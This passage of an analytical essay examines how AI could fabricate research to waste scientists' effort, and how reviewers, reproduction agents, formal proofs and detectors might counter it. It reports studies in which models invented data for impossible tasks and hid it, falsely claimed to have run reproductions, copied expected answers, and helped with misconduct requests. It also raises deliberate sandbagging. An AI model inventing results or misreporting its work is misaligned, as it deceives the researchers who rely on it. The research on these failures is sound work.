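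Jiang and colleagues then asked the reviewers to look for fabrication in a mix of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers with at least one concern rose from 57% to 86%, yet acceptance at the strict threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. The best detector was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It flagged 82% of the fabricated papers, but also 45% of the real ones.

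No human reviewed any of these papers, so the experiment cannot show how often GPT-5 would have fooled a human specialist. The thresholds came from papers written mostly by humans, and AI reviewers may prefer AI-written prose, which would exaggerate the acceptance rates. The reviewers saw only the manuscript and had no code or data to check. The models that wrote and reviewed the papers are now more than a year old, and their successors are better at both.

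There is a little evidence about newer AI reviewers. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests for AI research agents, includes a manuscript with a dataset in which all the results end in the same digits. A human reader would easily see this, but almost all the AI reviewers missed it and criticised smaller flaws. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 caught it, when running in Claude Code, the company's own agent software. The same model missed it in a different agent program. This was only one task, but it suggests that the result depends on the tools around a model as well as on the model itself. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that an AI reviewer without the code and results cannot tell whether an author invented all the supporting experiments. A human reviewer who receives only the text usually could not tell either.

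### AI papers that passed human review

Human reviewers have accepted papers written by AI, but the best-known examples report experiments that the AI really ran. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that chose its own research questions, wrote and ran the code, and wrote up the results. With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI but not which ones.

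Only one of the three papers scored high enough for acceptance, with 6, 7 and 6, and the team withdrew it as planned. This was a modest success, because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions and people had picked the most promising output at each stage. Scientific American reported that the paper was mediocre, and the team itself judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

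Other systems soon did better. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) reports that a paper by an AI system called Zochi passed peer review for the main 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, ranking in the top 8.2% of submissions. It also describes FARS, an automated system that in February 2026 completed 100 papers in 228 hours without human help, at an average cost of $1,040 each. A distractor could therefore produce a thousand papers for about $1 million, and probably for much less if the system ran no experiments.

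An AI can fabricate a convincing paper more easily than it can do genuine research, because it can make up whatever results it needs. If reviewers accept genuine papers by AI, they would presumably accept some fabricated ones too. But nobody seems to have tested this directly by sending a batch of AI-fabricated papers to unsuspecting human reviewers, which would waste their time and raise ethical problems. The preprints about bixonimania came close, but they never went through a journal's peer review and were full of deliberate jokes.

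### Will the models help?

Anyone who wants to use AI for deliberate distraction has to get it to cooperate. Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher working in a personal capacity, and arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg tested 13 models in a project published in January 2026. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes the requests, which ranged from an amateur asking where to post a theory of gravity to someone trying to ruin a competitor by submitting bad papers in the competitor's name. GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked only once. But in longer conversations with simple follow-ups, such as a request for more detail, every model eventually helped with at least some requests.

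In some cases the model that "helped" wrote the fraudulent material, and in others it only gave information that the user could apply. Grok-4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote a machine-learning paper with made-up results when asked, but introduced it as completely fictional. Anthropic's Claude models were the most resistant, and Grok and early versions of GPT were the least. Anthropic's own test used a stricter measure, counting how often a model produced content that somebody could use fraudulently. Claude Opus 4.6 did so about 1% of the time and Grok-3 more than 30%. Anthropic has an interest in how its product compares with a competitor's, and Alemi and Ginsparg relied on Anthropic's Claude Code to design and run most of their test. However, researchers at the University of Colorado also found a Claude model among the most resistant.

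Whether a model refuses to help with research misconduct depends heavily on how the request is worded. The Colorado team's *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested 16 models released between 2024 and 2026 on 270 misconduct scenarios, each written in four versions from blatant to thoroughly disguised. The models refused 79% of the most blatant requests but only 28% of the most disguised. Newer models generally refused more often. Fabrication was one of the subjects on which models refused least, while they were stricter about experiments on people and animals.

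Models usually recognise misconduct even when a request disguises it, but they often comply anyway. Meguimtsop and Acuna asked eight models whether a request would involve misconduct and, separately, asked them to carry it out. The models recognised 91% of the most disguised requests as misconduct, yet complied with 66% of those they had recognised. Across all the requests, compliance after recognition ranged from 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 73% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The recognition rate somewhat overstates how well the models identify misconduct, because they also labelled about a quarter of legitimate requests as misconduct.

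Developers could close much of this gap simply by adding a standing instruction. When Meguimtsop and Acuna added one that reminded the models of the principles of responsible research, refusals of improper requests rose from 58% to 86%, while refusals of legitimate requests rose only from 2% to 4%. An instruction to assess each request before answering worked about as well.

These safeguards should discourage a researcher tempted to invent a few data points with whatever chatbot is at hand. They are much weaker against a determined distractor, who needs only one capable model that will cooperate. Anyone can download some models and run them without the developer's instructions or monitoring. The distractor could also ask for each part of a fabrication separately, so no single request looked improper. None of these tests covers a long project of that kind. Refusals still have some effect if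 the most resistant models are also the best at fabrication, because the distractor must then use a weaker one.

### When nobody asks for a fabrication

AI systems sometimes invent results even when the user wants honest ones. Yang and colleagues gave seven models 33 research tasks that could not be completed honestly, for example because the data file was empty. The right response was to stop and explain the problem. The models committed outright misconduct in 36 of the 231 runs (16%), and their work was otherwise unsound in another 19%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed outright misconduct in one run and Kimi 2.5 Pro in twelve.

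All seven models invented data in the tasks where the data were missing. In one task, Claude received a sensor data table with column headings but no rows. It reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, described the condition of four machines that did not exist, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them.

Yang and colleagues tested how much of this came from their instructions, which had forbidden the models to stop or report failure. They ran the missing-data tasks 63 times with those instructions and 63 times without them.

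| | Told not to stop | Free to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task with invented data | 57% | 56% |
| Hid the invention | 21% | 3% |

The pressure made the models hide that they had invented numbers but hardly affected whether they invented them. The sample is small, with three tasks of each type, and Yang and colleagues graded the runs themselves without measuring how well the graders agreed. Still, a hurried scientist could easily miss a disclosure at the end of a long report, and the invented numbers might then reach a paper whose human authors believed it was honest.

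According to Yang and colleagues, these models filled gaps because their training rewards finished work. None of them was trying to slow research down, and their errors would be scattered across many subjects. To distract a field, a system would have to choose a target and produce false results that specialists there wanted to test.

An AI system that scientists already rely on might also slow a field by deliberately doing poor work in it without saying so, but Yang and colleagues did not test for that.

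No documented case shows an AI system distracting a research field on its own initiative. That is only moderately reassuring, because people might mistake a successful attempt for ordinary error or for fraud by the human authors.

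## Does AI make checking cheaper too?

AI models that can fabricate a paper can also help check one, but how much they help depends on what the check requires. In mathematics, a computer can now check within minutes whether a huge formal proof is valid. In computing and data analysis, AI agents can rerun an experiment for about $12 an attempt, though they often fail and sometimes report results they never obtained. In laboratory and clinical science, a decisive check still requires samples, instruments or patients.

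### Proofs that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof, which he had found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, so nobody could have refereed it by reading it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

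Lean is a proof assistant whose core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier results under fixed rules. Several other independently written checkers also accepted the Riemann proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the fastest took less than four minutes on 64 processor threads.

Checkers can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner responded by writing a checker that has been proved never to accept a false proof, and it was among those that accepted the Riemann proof. He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody told it to. A distractor could tell it to, but the false proof would have to fool several checkers.

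A person must still check that the formal statement matches the theorem the author claims to have proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's last theorem as an example:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It therefore has no valid proof. A deceiver would do better with a statement that is true but weaker than the advertised theorem. Such mismatches already occur innocently. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code for a theorem. In about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

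The amount people have to read varies enormously. For the Riemann proof, it is about twenty lines, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains clause by clause. For a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and the Xena post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

Formal proofs have also become much faster to write. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI agents wrote one for Fermat's last theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians who doubt a surprising theorem can therefore reasonably ask for a formal proof before they spend months on it. A false theorem could still waste their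 time if its author offered only an ordinary written argument.

Certification does not explain why a theorem is true. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the proof in conventional language, but it is unfinished and relies on thirteen statements that it does not fully prove. Mathematicians may need a long time to understand the proof, but they already know that the result is true.

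### Testing a paper against its own code

Computational results are also relatively easy to check if the authors publish their code and data. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, describes a method that uses an AI coding agent.

1. The agent lists every numerical result in the paper's tables and results section, along with the label of every figure. Each counts as one claim.
2. It reads the code and any stored logs, looking for contradictions with the paper.
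3. If reading doesn't settle a claim, it runs the experiment.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to 144 AI-written papers, which contained 6,978 claims.

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code or its output supports the claim | 50.0% |
| No code files, or insufficient evidence | The agent cannot tell | 28.8% (both verdicts together) |
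| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from those described | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code carries out a different procedure | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The code or its logs give different numbers | 3.0% |

"Fabrication" here includes wrong formulas and programming bugs, and the method does not test whether anyone meant to deceive. But some cases were blatant. In one paper, the program that supposedly measured a success rate just added random noise to a fixed value of 85%.

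The sample included 54 papers from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers written mainly by AI. The method found at least one fabrication in 70% of them, and in 59% of the accepted papers. The conference's AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 142 of the 1,027 fabricated claims, probably because they mostly looked for contradictions within the text and rarely compared it with the code.

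FabScore is usually right when it reports a fabrication. Human experts reviewed 144 fabrications it reported in 30 papers with Claude Code as its agent, and confirmed 142 of them (98.6%). Nobody measured how many it missed, but the number may be large. With OpenAI's Codex as its agent, FabScore found 270 confirmed fabrications in the same papers, but it also raised many more false alarms than with Claude Code. If the two agents divided the papers into claims the same way, Claude Code caught at most 53% of the fabrications.

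Some of these checks do not need an AI model. *VeriLoop* (2026) describes simple scripts that look for each reported number in the experiment's output files and search the code for results typed in by hand. Chen and colleagues found that 86% of result fabrications contradicted existing logs, so scripts like these could catch many of them at almost no cost.

Both kinds of check test only whether a paper agrees with its own code and logs, so a careful distractor could evade them. If the distractor withholds the code, FabScore cannot produce a verdict. If the distractor invents a dataset and publishes ordinary code that analyses it correctly, the numbers will match and FabScore would probably mark them as verified.

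Readers can sometimes catch an error just by opening the data. *Trust, but Clone the Repo* describes a study of news articles that supposedly covered January 1990 to November 2025, and reports that the public dataset contained only 61 articles, none from before July 2011. It adds that anyone can confirm this in a few minutes.

### Agents that reproduce published papers

Reanalysis used to take a lot of skilled labour. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) cites a project in which 507 analysts spent several years reanalysing 100 studies. Several groups have now tested whether AI agents can do similar work.

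In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents the original data and code for 54 papers. Nearly all the tasks used results that people had already reproduced by hand, so the test measured the agents' ability rather than the papers' reproducibility. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) describes a harder test on 48 social science papers, in which the agents had to write the code themselves. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 machine-learning papers.

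| Test | What the agents received | Best agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Data and code | Every tested result in 78% of papers |
| *Read the Paper, Write the Code* | No original code | Over 40% of statistical estimates matched exactly |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Code, data and trained models | 41% of papers |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Code but no trained models | 27% of papers |
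| Salunkhe and colleagues | No code | 15% of papers |

The last three rows probably understate what AI can do now, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money. Agents also struggle in other sciences. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites one 2026 test in which no agent reproduced a physics paper from start to finish, and another in which the best agents completed 20 of 97 full scientific workflows.

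The attempts are still cheap. In the machine-learning test, each cost an average of $12.21 for computing and AI use, or $66 for every successful reproduction. At these prices a journal could afford to try to reproduce every computational paper it was about to accept, but a failure by the agent would not be enough reason to reject a paper. The best agent failed on 59% of the papers with complete releases. If all of those papers were sound, and the agent failed on every false paper, a failure would be only 1.7 times as likely for a false paper as for a sound one.

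The largest trial so far had the same difficulty. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in 2026 in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test papers from a major machine-learning conference. They examined 2,226 papers and fully reproduced 266. They disputed or contradicted at least one claim in 23% of the papers. However, different teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, and someone has to spend more time finding out who was right. Hugging Face offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 people who joined, according to its *Reproducing ICML 2026*. That comes to at most $15,000, or less than $7 a paper, not counting the participants' time.

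An AI checker's own report is not reliable evidence that it did the check. In tests by Salunkhe and colleagues, one agent claimed 43 successful reproductions, but a separate AI auditor that examined its logs confirmed only 10. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) documents ten cases in which a model claimed to have run a calculation but had not.

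Knowing the answer in advance can also mislead agents. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing. Claude Code recognised all ten when it had only the remaining files. When it could also read the published paper, it recognised 63%, because it tended to copy the expected number from the text. *Trust, but Clone the Repo* describes a materials-science test in which an agent matched a reported accuracy of 0.89 almost perfectly by measuring accuracy on the wrong subset of the data. Journals could reduce these problems by hiding the published numbers from the agent and having someone else inspect its logs.

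### Samples, instruments and patients

An AI agent cannot grow a tumour in a mouse or recruit patients for a trial. It can at most examine the paper and reanalyse the data, and often it cannot even start. O'Connell's *ClaroAI-Bench*, a set of tests based on 35 biomedical papers, counts finding the data, gaining access to them and obtaining the code as parts of the job that come before any analysis, and scores each separately.

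The gap between the cost of making a claim and the cost of testing it is widest in laboratory science. Fabricating a laboratory study would probably cost less than the roughly $1,000 that the automated system FARS spent on each paper, whereas a careful replication in cancer biology cost about $50,000.

### Detectors that read only the paper

Software that could recognise a fabrication from the manuscript alone would help in every field. The most promising example is TAB-AUDIT, which examines tables of results without needing the code or raw data.

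TAB-AUDIT works on the principle that an AI can easily imitate a table's headings but has more trouble with its numbers. A language model reads the words and the digits separately and calculates how surprising it finds each, using a measure called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens (words, parts of words or digits), and pᵢ is the probability the model gave token i after seeing the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In fabricated tables, the digits tend to have unusually high perplexity compared with the words. TAB-AUDIT combines this difference with simpler signs, such as numbers that are too regular or too neatly sorted.

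Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) trained and tested the detector in *TAB-AUDIT* on about 1,000 real papers on language processing and a similar number that GPT-4o had fabricated on the same topics. They measured its performance by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fabricated paper a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

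TAB-AUDIT scored 0.987 on papers of the kind it had trained on, but 0.883 on papers fabricated by a newer model, GPT-5.2. This means that when it compared a fabricated paper with a genuine one, it ranked them wrongly about 12% of the time instead of 1%, even though nobody had tried to evade it. Three doctoral students who judged single tables scored 0.66, but their test was small and the task was slightly different.

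Huang and colleagues compared papers by humans with papers that were entirely machine-made. They did not test honest papers in which an AI had run real experiments and written up the results, though such papers are becoming common. They also did not test papers in other subjects, where tables may look quite different.

### Why most flagged papers would be genuine

Even a good detector gives many false alarms when fabrication is rare. Suppose that 1% of papers are fabricated, and that a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of genuine papers. Out of 10,000 papers, 100 are fabricated and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine papers. The share of flagged papers that are fabricated is

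90 / (90 + 495) = 15%

An editor who rejected every flagged paper would turn away more than five honest papers for each fabricated one. The detectors in the BadScientist experiment were much weaker. The best one flagged 45% of real papers, and only one in 55 of its flags would be correct.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common fabrication is. If paper mills had targeted a journal and 20% of its submissions were fabricated, 82% of the flags would be correct. Reducing false alarms also helps. If the detector flagged only 0.5% of genuine papers, 65% of its flags would be correct even when only 1% of papers were fabricated.

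The sensible use for such a detector is to decide which authors to ask for more evidence. In the first example, an editor could request raw data for 585 papers instead of 10,000 and still cover 90% of the fabricated ones. This would save everyone a lot of time, provided the raw data were harder to fake than the table.

### Do fabricators or checkers gain more?

Kamitani and Shirakawa expect AI to speed up making claims more than verifying them, which would favour fabricators. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) raises the same concern. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records and concluded that trustworthy evaluation is now the main bottleneck. AI can produce papers and reviews very quickly, but people still have to check whether the evidence is sound, which is slow and laborious.

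Fabricators can also adapt. If a detector is public, they can run it on their own drafts and submit only the ones that pass. Wang and colleagues argue that fixed tests therefore overstate how reliable AI reviewers will be in practice. However, they acknowledge that there is less direct evidence of how authors respond once journals introduce new rules.

The best argument that checkers have the advantage is that a fabricator has to avoid every contradiction, because a checker needs to find only one. Checkers also have more time, since a published paper stays the same while the tools for examining it improve. For example, a statistical analysis exposed Yoshitaka Fujii's trials years after he published them. Checkers can use the same AI models as fabricators, and thousands of them can share what they find.

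Extra time for checking helps much less against deliberate distraction than against ordinary fraud, because only a check quick enough to stop people from starting a replication will save much effort.

Checkers probably have the advantage wherever they can test a claim against something the fabricator does not control. In mathematics they can check a proof against the rules of logic, and in much of machine learning they can rerun the method on public datasets. Fabricators have the advantage where the evidence is private or expensive to recreate, as it often is in medicine, biology and studies of companies.

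### Signed data and stored samples

One way to help checkers in those fields is to improve provenance, the record of where data came from and what has happened to them since. The simplest tool is a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes completely if anybody alters a single character of the file. Sutherland published hashes for the Riemann proof so that anyone who downloads the 7.7-gigabyte file can confirm that it is the one he checked. A hash shows only that a file has not changed, so checkers cannot use it to tell whether the data were invented.

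Instruments could go further by signing their own data. A microscope, for example, would contain a secret key and use it to sign each image file as soon as it took the picture. Anyone with the matching public key could then confirm that the file came from that microscope and that nobody had edited it. An AI could still invent an image, but it could not produce a valid signature without the key.

This would not stop someone from putting the wrong sample under a genuine microscope, or from extracting the key. It would take years to spread, since laboratories keep expensive instruments for a long time. Until then, honest researchers with older equipment could not authenticate their data this way. But a fabricator would need access to a real instrument, which would be a serious obstacle for an anonymous outsider or an AI system working alone.

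A stored sample is stronger evidence because scientists can test it directly, as they did with the samples RIKEN had kept from the STAP research. Samples can't always be stored, since some materials decay and no sample can replace the patients in a clinical trial. When they can be, one laboratory could test the original material before a hundred others tried to make it.

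## How much research effort could a capable AI divert?

A false claim that catches researchers' attention would probably divert one to ten person-years of their effort, and a few hundred in an extreme case. Most false claims would divert almost none, because nobody would act on them. A capable AI could release many false claims, but researchers would stop testing striking claims if nearly all of them turned out to be false. Dull claims are probably the greater danger, since people build on them without testing them. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate, so the figures below are an original calculation, and several inputs are guesses.

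### The cost of one false claim

Once a false result has got past the screeners, some teams test it and others build on it. The diverted effort is

D = n × h + r × L × k

where

- n is the number of teams that test the claim at once;
- h is the time each of them spends;
- r is the number of teams a year that start building on it;
- L is the number of years before researchers stop believing it;
- k is the time each of those teams spends before it gives up.

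In a rush, 30 two-person teams might each spend three weeks on a claim, for a total of 180 person-weeks, or about four person-years at 46 working weeks a year. With a slow falsehood, ten new teams might start building on it each year for two and a half years. If each team spends one person-year, the total is 25 person-years.

The documented cases suggest wide ranges for all five inputs.

| | Low | Middle | High |
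|---|---|---|---|
| Teams testing the claim (n) | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| Person-weeks each (h) | 4 | 7 | 20 |
| Total for testing, in person-years | 0.9 | 7.6 | 87 |
| Teams a year that build on it (r) | 0.5 | 2 | 20 |
| Years before they stop (L) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Person-years each (k) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Total for building, in person-years | 0.4 | 5 | 260 |

The high value of n is the upper guess for both LK-99 and STAP. Seven person-weeks is the estimate for an LK-99 team, and 20 person-weeks is close to the five months that a careful test in cancer biology would take one person. The values of L come from the time journals take to retract fraudulent papers, including those by senior researchers. Retraction times probably overstate L for frauds that specialists dismissed early, and they leave out frauds that nobody has caught.

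The least certain input is r. Azoulay and colleagues' data imply that the average retracted biomedical paper gets only 1.3 citations from closely related papers before its retraction. At about two person-years per citing paper, the loss is about 2.5 person-years, so the 25 in the example would require an unusually influential falsehood. The high figure is a guess at how much effort a paper as famous as the one on amyloid-beta *56 might divert.

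The two high totals are upper limits, because each is the product of several unlikely values. A single claim would hardly ever occupy 200 teams for six and a half years, since that many teams testing it would expose it much sooner.

These amounts are tiny compared with all scientific research. *How many people in the world do research and development?* cites a UNESCO figure of 7.8 million full-time researchers in 2013 and calls it an undercount. The number of scientists rose by 13.7% between 2014 and 2018, according to Global Issues' *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science* (2021). Nine million researchers do 25 person-years of work in less than 20 seconds.

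The effect would be larger in a subfield of 300 people. If all 30 teams in the fast rush belonged to it, the rush would take up a fifth of the subfield's working time for three weeks, or 1.3% of its working time for the year. The slow falsehood would take up about 3% of the subfield's time for two and a half years. In a specialty of 30 people, it would take up a third of their time over the same period.

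### How many false claims before people stop testing?

Suppose that a surprising claim has a probability p of being true, that confirming a true one is worth V, and that a test costs c. A test is worth making if

p × V > c

If g real claims and f fake ones appear each year and nobody can tell them apart, the probability that a given claim is real is p = g/(g + f). Suppose there is one real discovery a year, and its value, V, is ten times the cost of testing a claim, c. Testing is then worthwhile as long as there are fewer than nine fakes a year. With more than nine, a sensible laboratory ignores every such claim, including the real one.

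The table gives the results if each test takes one person-year and a real discovery is worth ten.

| Fakes a year | Tests made | Spent on fakes | Value left after all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ten fakes, the diverted effort falls to zero, but the field is worse off than with eight because it loses the real discovery. Diverted effort is therefore a poor measure of harm once researchers have become wary. The table also implies that sensible testers never put more effort into fakes than g × (V − c), the value of the real discoveries minus the effort of testing them.

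Real laboratories could exceed this limit because they do not know how many claims are fake and would learn only by wasting effort on some of them. Scientists also want to be first, so a team may value a discovery more than the field does. But scientists do not treat all claims alike, so a fake from a stranger might do little to discredit a claim from a well-known group.

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, adds this last point to a similar model. Readers can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it without checking, and they judge it by the author's reputation, meaning the probability that the author's papers are correct. If using a correct result is worth V and using a wrong one does harm B, then readers

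- ignore the paper if the author's reputation is below c/V;
- trust it if the reputation is at least 1 − c/B;
- check it if the reputation lies between the two.

With V = 10, B = 20 and c = 1, readers check authors whose reputations lie between 10% and 95%. As papers become easier to write and more numerous, attention becomes scarcer and c rises. At c = 5, readers check only authors between 50% and 75%. They no longer read outsiders below 50% or check established authors above 75%. A large increase in papers would therefore make it harder for an unknown distractor to divert research effort, but easier for one with a good reputation.

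Distrust can also spread to honest work, as it does after retractions for fraud. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* describes researchers starting to wonder whether any given review article is a serious effort or an AI-generated summary.

Kuhle's result reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing. Readers then check a wider range of authors and consider outsiders' work again. This could happen in mathematics and much of computing, where checking now takes very little effort, but it is harder to imagine in cancer biology.

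### Does self-correction fail suddenly?

In *AI makes fraud scaleable*, the physicist Quintanilla argues that science could break down abruptly. He compares it with other systems that correct their own errors, such as quantum computers and cells copying DNA. As errors become more common, these systems slow down but keep working, until the error rate passes a threshold and they fail all at once. Quintanilla thinks it is reasonable to assume that science has such a threshold too, but he acknowledges that there is no quantitative theory of science that could be used to locate it.

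The analogy alone is weak evidence, because a cell has one copying mechanism while science has many kinds of check that work separately. Several models give it more support. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, define verification pressure as

pressure = claims per year × cost of a decisive check / checking capacity per year

Below 1, a community can check everything. Above 1, it can check only a share q = 1/pressure, and it judges the rest by appearances. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is then

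correlation = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² × noise)

where "noise" compares the errors in judging by appearances with the real differences between papers. If noise is 1, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.89 when pressure reaches 2, to 0.80 at a pressure of 4 and to 0.74 at 10. Judgement gets worse steadily, without a cliff. Authors' behaviour may be less stable. In the same model, authors put less effort into being right as checks become rarer, and past a certain point they put in none, even at a journal whose decisions still look sound.

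Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, describe a feedback loop that could cause a faster decline. When there are too many submissions for the available reviewers, journals use less qualified people or ask more of the reviewers they have. Reviews become less accurate, so more authors submit to journals that would once have been out of reach, and submissions rise again. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, finds that even if an editor always makes the best possible decisions, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may shrink once ambitious work becomes easy enough to imitate. Such work used to be hard to imitate, which helped editors tell strong researchers from weak ones. Reviewers also volunteer less time because reviewing achieves less. Making research easier to produce would not cause this damage if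 editors could observe quality directly.

A single claim can also have a tipping point. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, model a community that tests a claim repeatedly but sees only the published results. In one of their examples, a test wrongly supports a false claim 20% of the time and wrongly contradicts a true one 40% of the time. Laboratories publish all their positive results but only a tenth of their negative ones, and the false claim usually becomes accepted as fact. By the model's equations, belief in the false claim tends to rise whenever laboratories publish less than about 40% of their negative results. Real laboratories may well publish less than that. Nissen and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant trials in which 37 of 38 positive results were published as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative results were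 published as negative.

A sudden failure therefore seems possible for one question or one small specialty. It is much less likely for science as a whole, because V, c and the ease of checking vary too much between fields for all the fields to cross a threshold together. The switch in the simple p × V model is abrupt only because every laboratory in it has the same costs. So far the strain on peer review has grown gradually. Achim cites data from a large submission system in which reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024.

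### What happened to curl

Some software projects have already received many false claims. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data, which has a security team of seven. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained about people sending in AI-written reports of security flaws that did not exist. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours, a total of 1.5 to 12 person-hours. Eight had arrived in the previous week, and some team members had only about three hours a week for curl.

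By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine, but the team kept checking them. By the rule above, a genuine report must have been worth more than 20 times the effort of checking a report, which is plausible when missing a genuine one could expose users to attack. Many scientific claims are worth less than that to the people who would have to test them.

Stenberg's attempts to filter the reports mostly failed. According to LWN, he asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day, though public shaming helped a little. At the start of February 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

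In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg reported that the false reports had almost disappeared by the spring. Curl was again confirming 15% or 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, and many of the other reports identified ordinary bugs. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from ending the payments and how much from better AI models.

The workload still grew. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying in May that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. In July the curl team refused all vulnerability reports for a month and returned to code it had been neglecting. Stenberg writes in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that he did not yet know whether attackers had benefited, but would be surprised if they had. He recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once in November.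 Five were real vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards.

True claims can evidently exhaust the people who check them as much as false claims can. As AI produces more genuine results, scientists will have less time to test any of them, and fake results meant to distract scientists would have to compete with more real ones for attention.

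The comparison with curl has limits. Developers can test a bug report in hours, and curl's developers feel obliged to read every one, whereas a scientist can ignore a preprint. The people who sent false reports to curl mostly wanted money or thought they were helping. Ending payments for bug reports would not discourage someone who wanted to waste the team's time.

### Applying the estimate to the three routes

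At the middle values, a striking claim that set off a rush to replicate it would divert about eight person-years of research effort. A distractor with a capable AI could prepare dozens of such claims, but the AI cannot increase the number of laboratories able to test them, and each claim exposed would make the next less credible. Ten rushes a year would divert about 76 person-years, but researchers in any one field would probably fall for no more than two or three.

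Minor papers take up reviewers' time in proportion to their number, at least at first. At 12 hours each, a thousand conference papers take nearly seven person-years to review. That time is worth roughly $800,000, slightly less than the $1 million it would cost the automated system FARS to produce the papers with real experiments.

Publishers might not notice thousands of false papers spread across all of science. Achim reports that submissions to Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025. Ten thousand false papers would equal about five days' worth of that increase. But in a specialty whose journals receive a few hundred papers a year, even one thousand would do serious damage.

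Reviewers' time is also limited. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that if the number of manuscripts grows k-fold while reviewing capacity stays fixed, the checking per manuscript falls to about 1/k of its previous level. Once reviewers are at capacity, extra manuscripts don't increase the total time they spend reviewing, but they leave less of it for genuine papers.

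Journals could reduce the time it takes to review a flood of submissions. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes that twenty peers first sort short summaries of the papers, each peer handling about ten an hour, which takes a total of two hours per paper instead of 12. In its simulations, the system still worked well when every judgement was twice as noisy as today's. But a summary shows whether a result would be interesting, and an AI can easily invent an interesting result.

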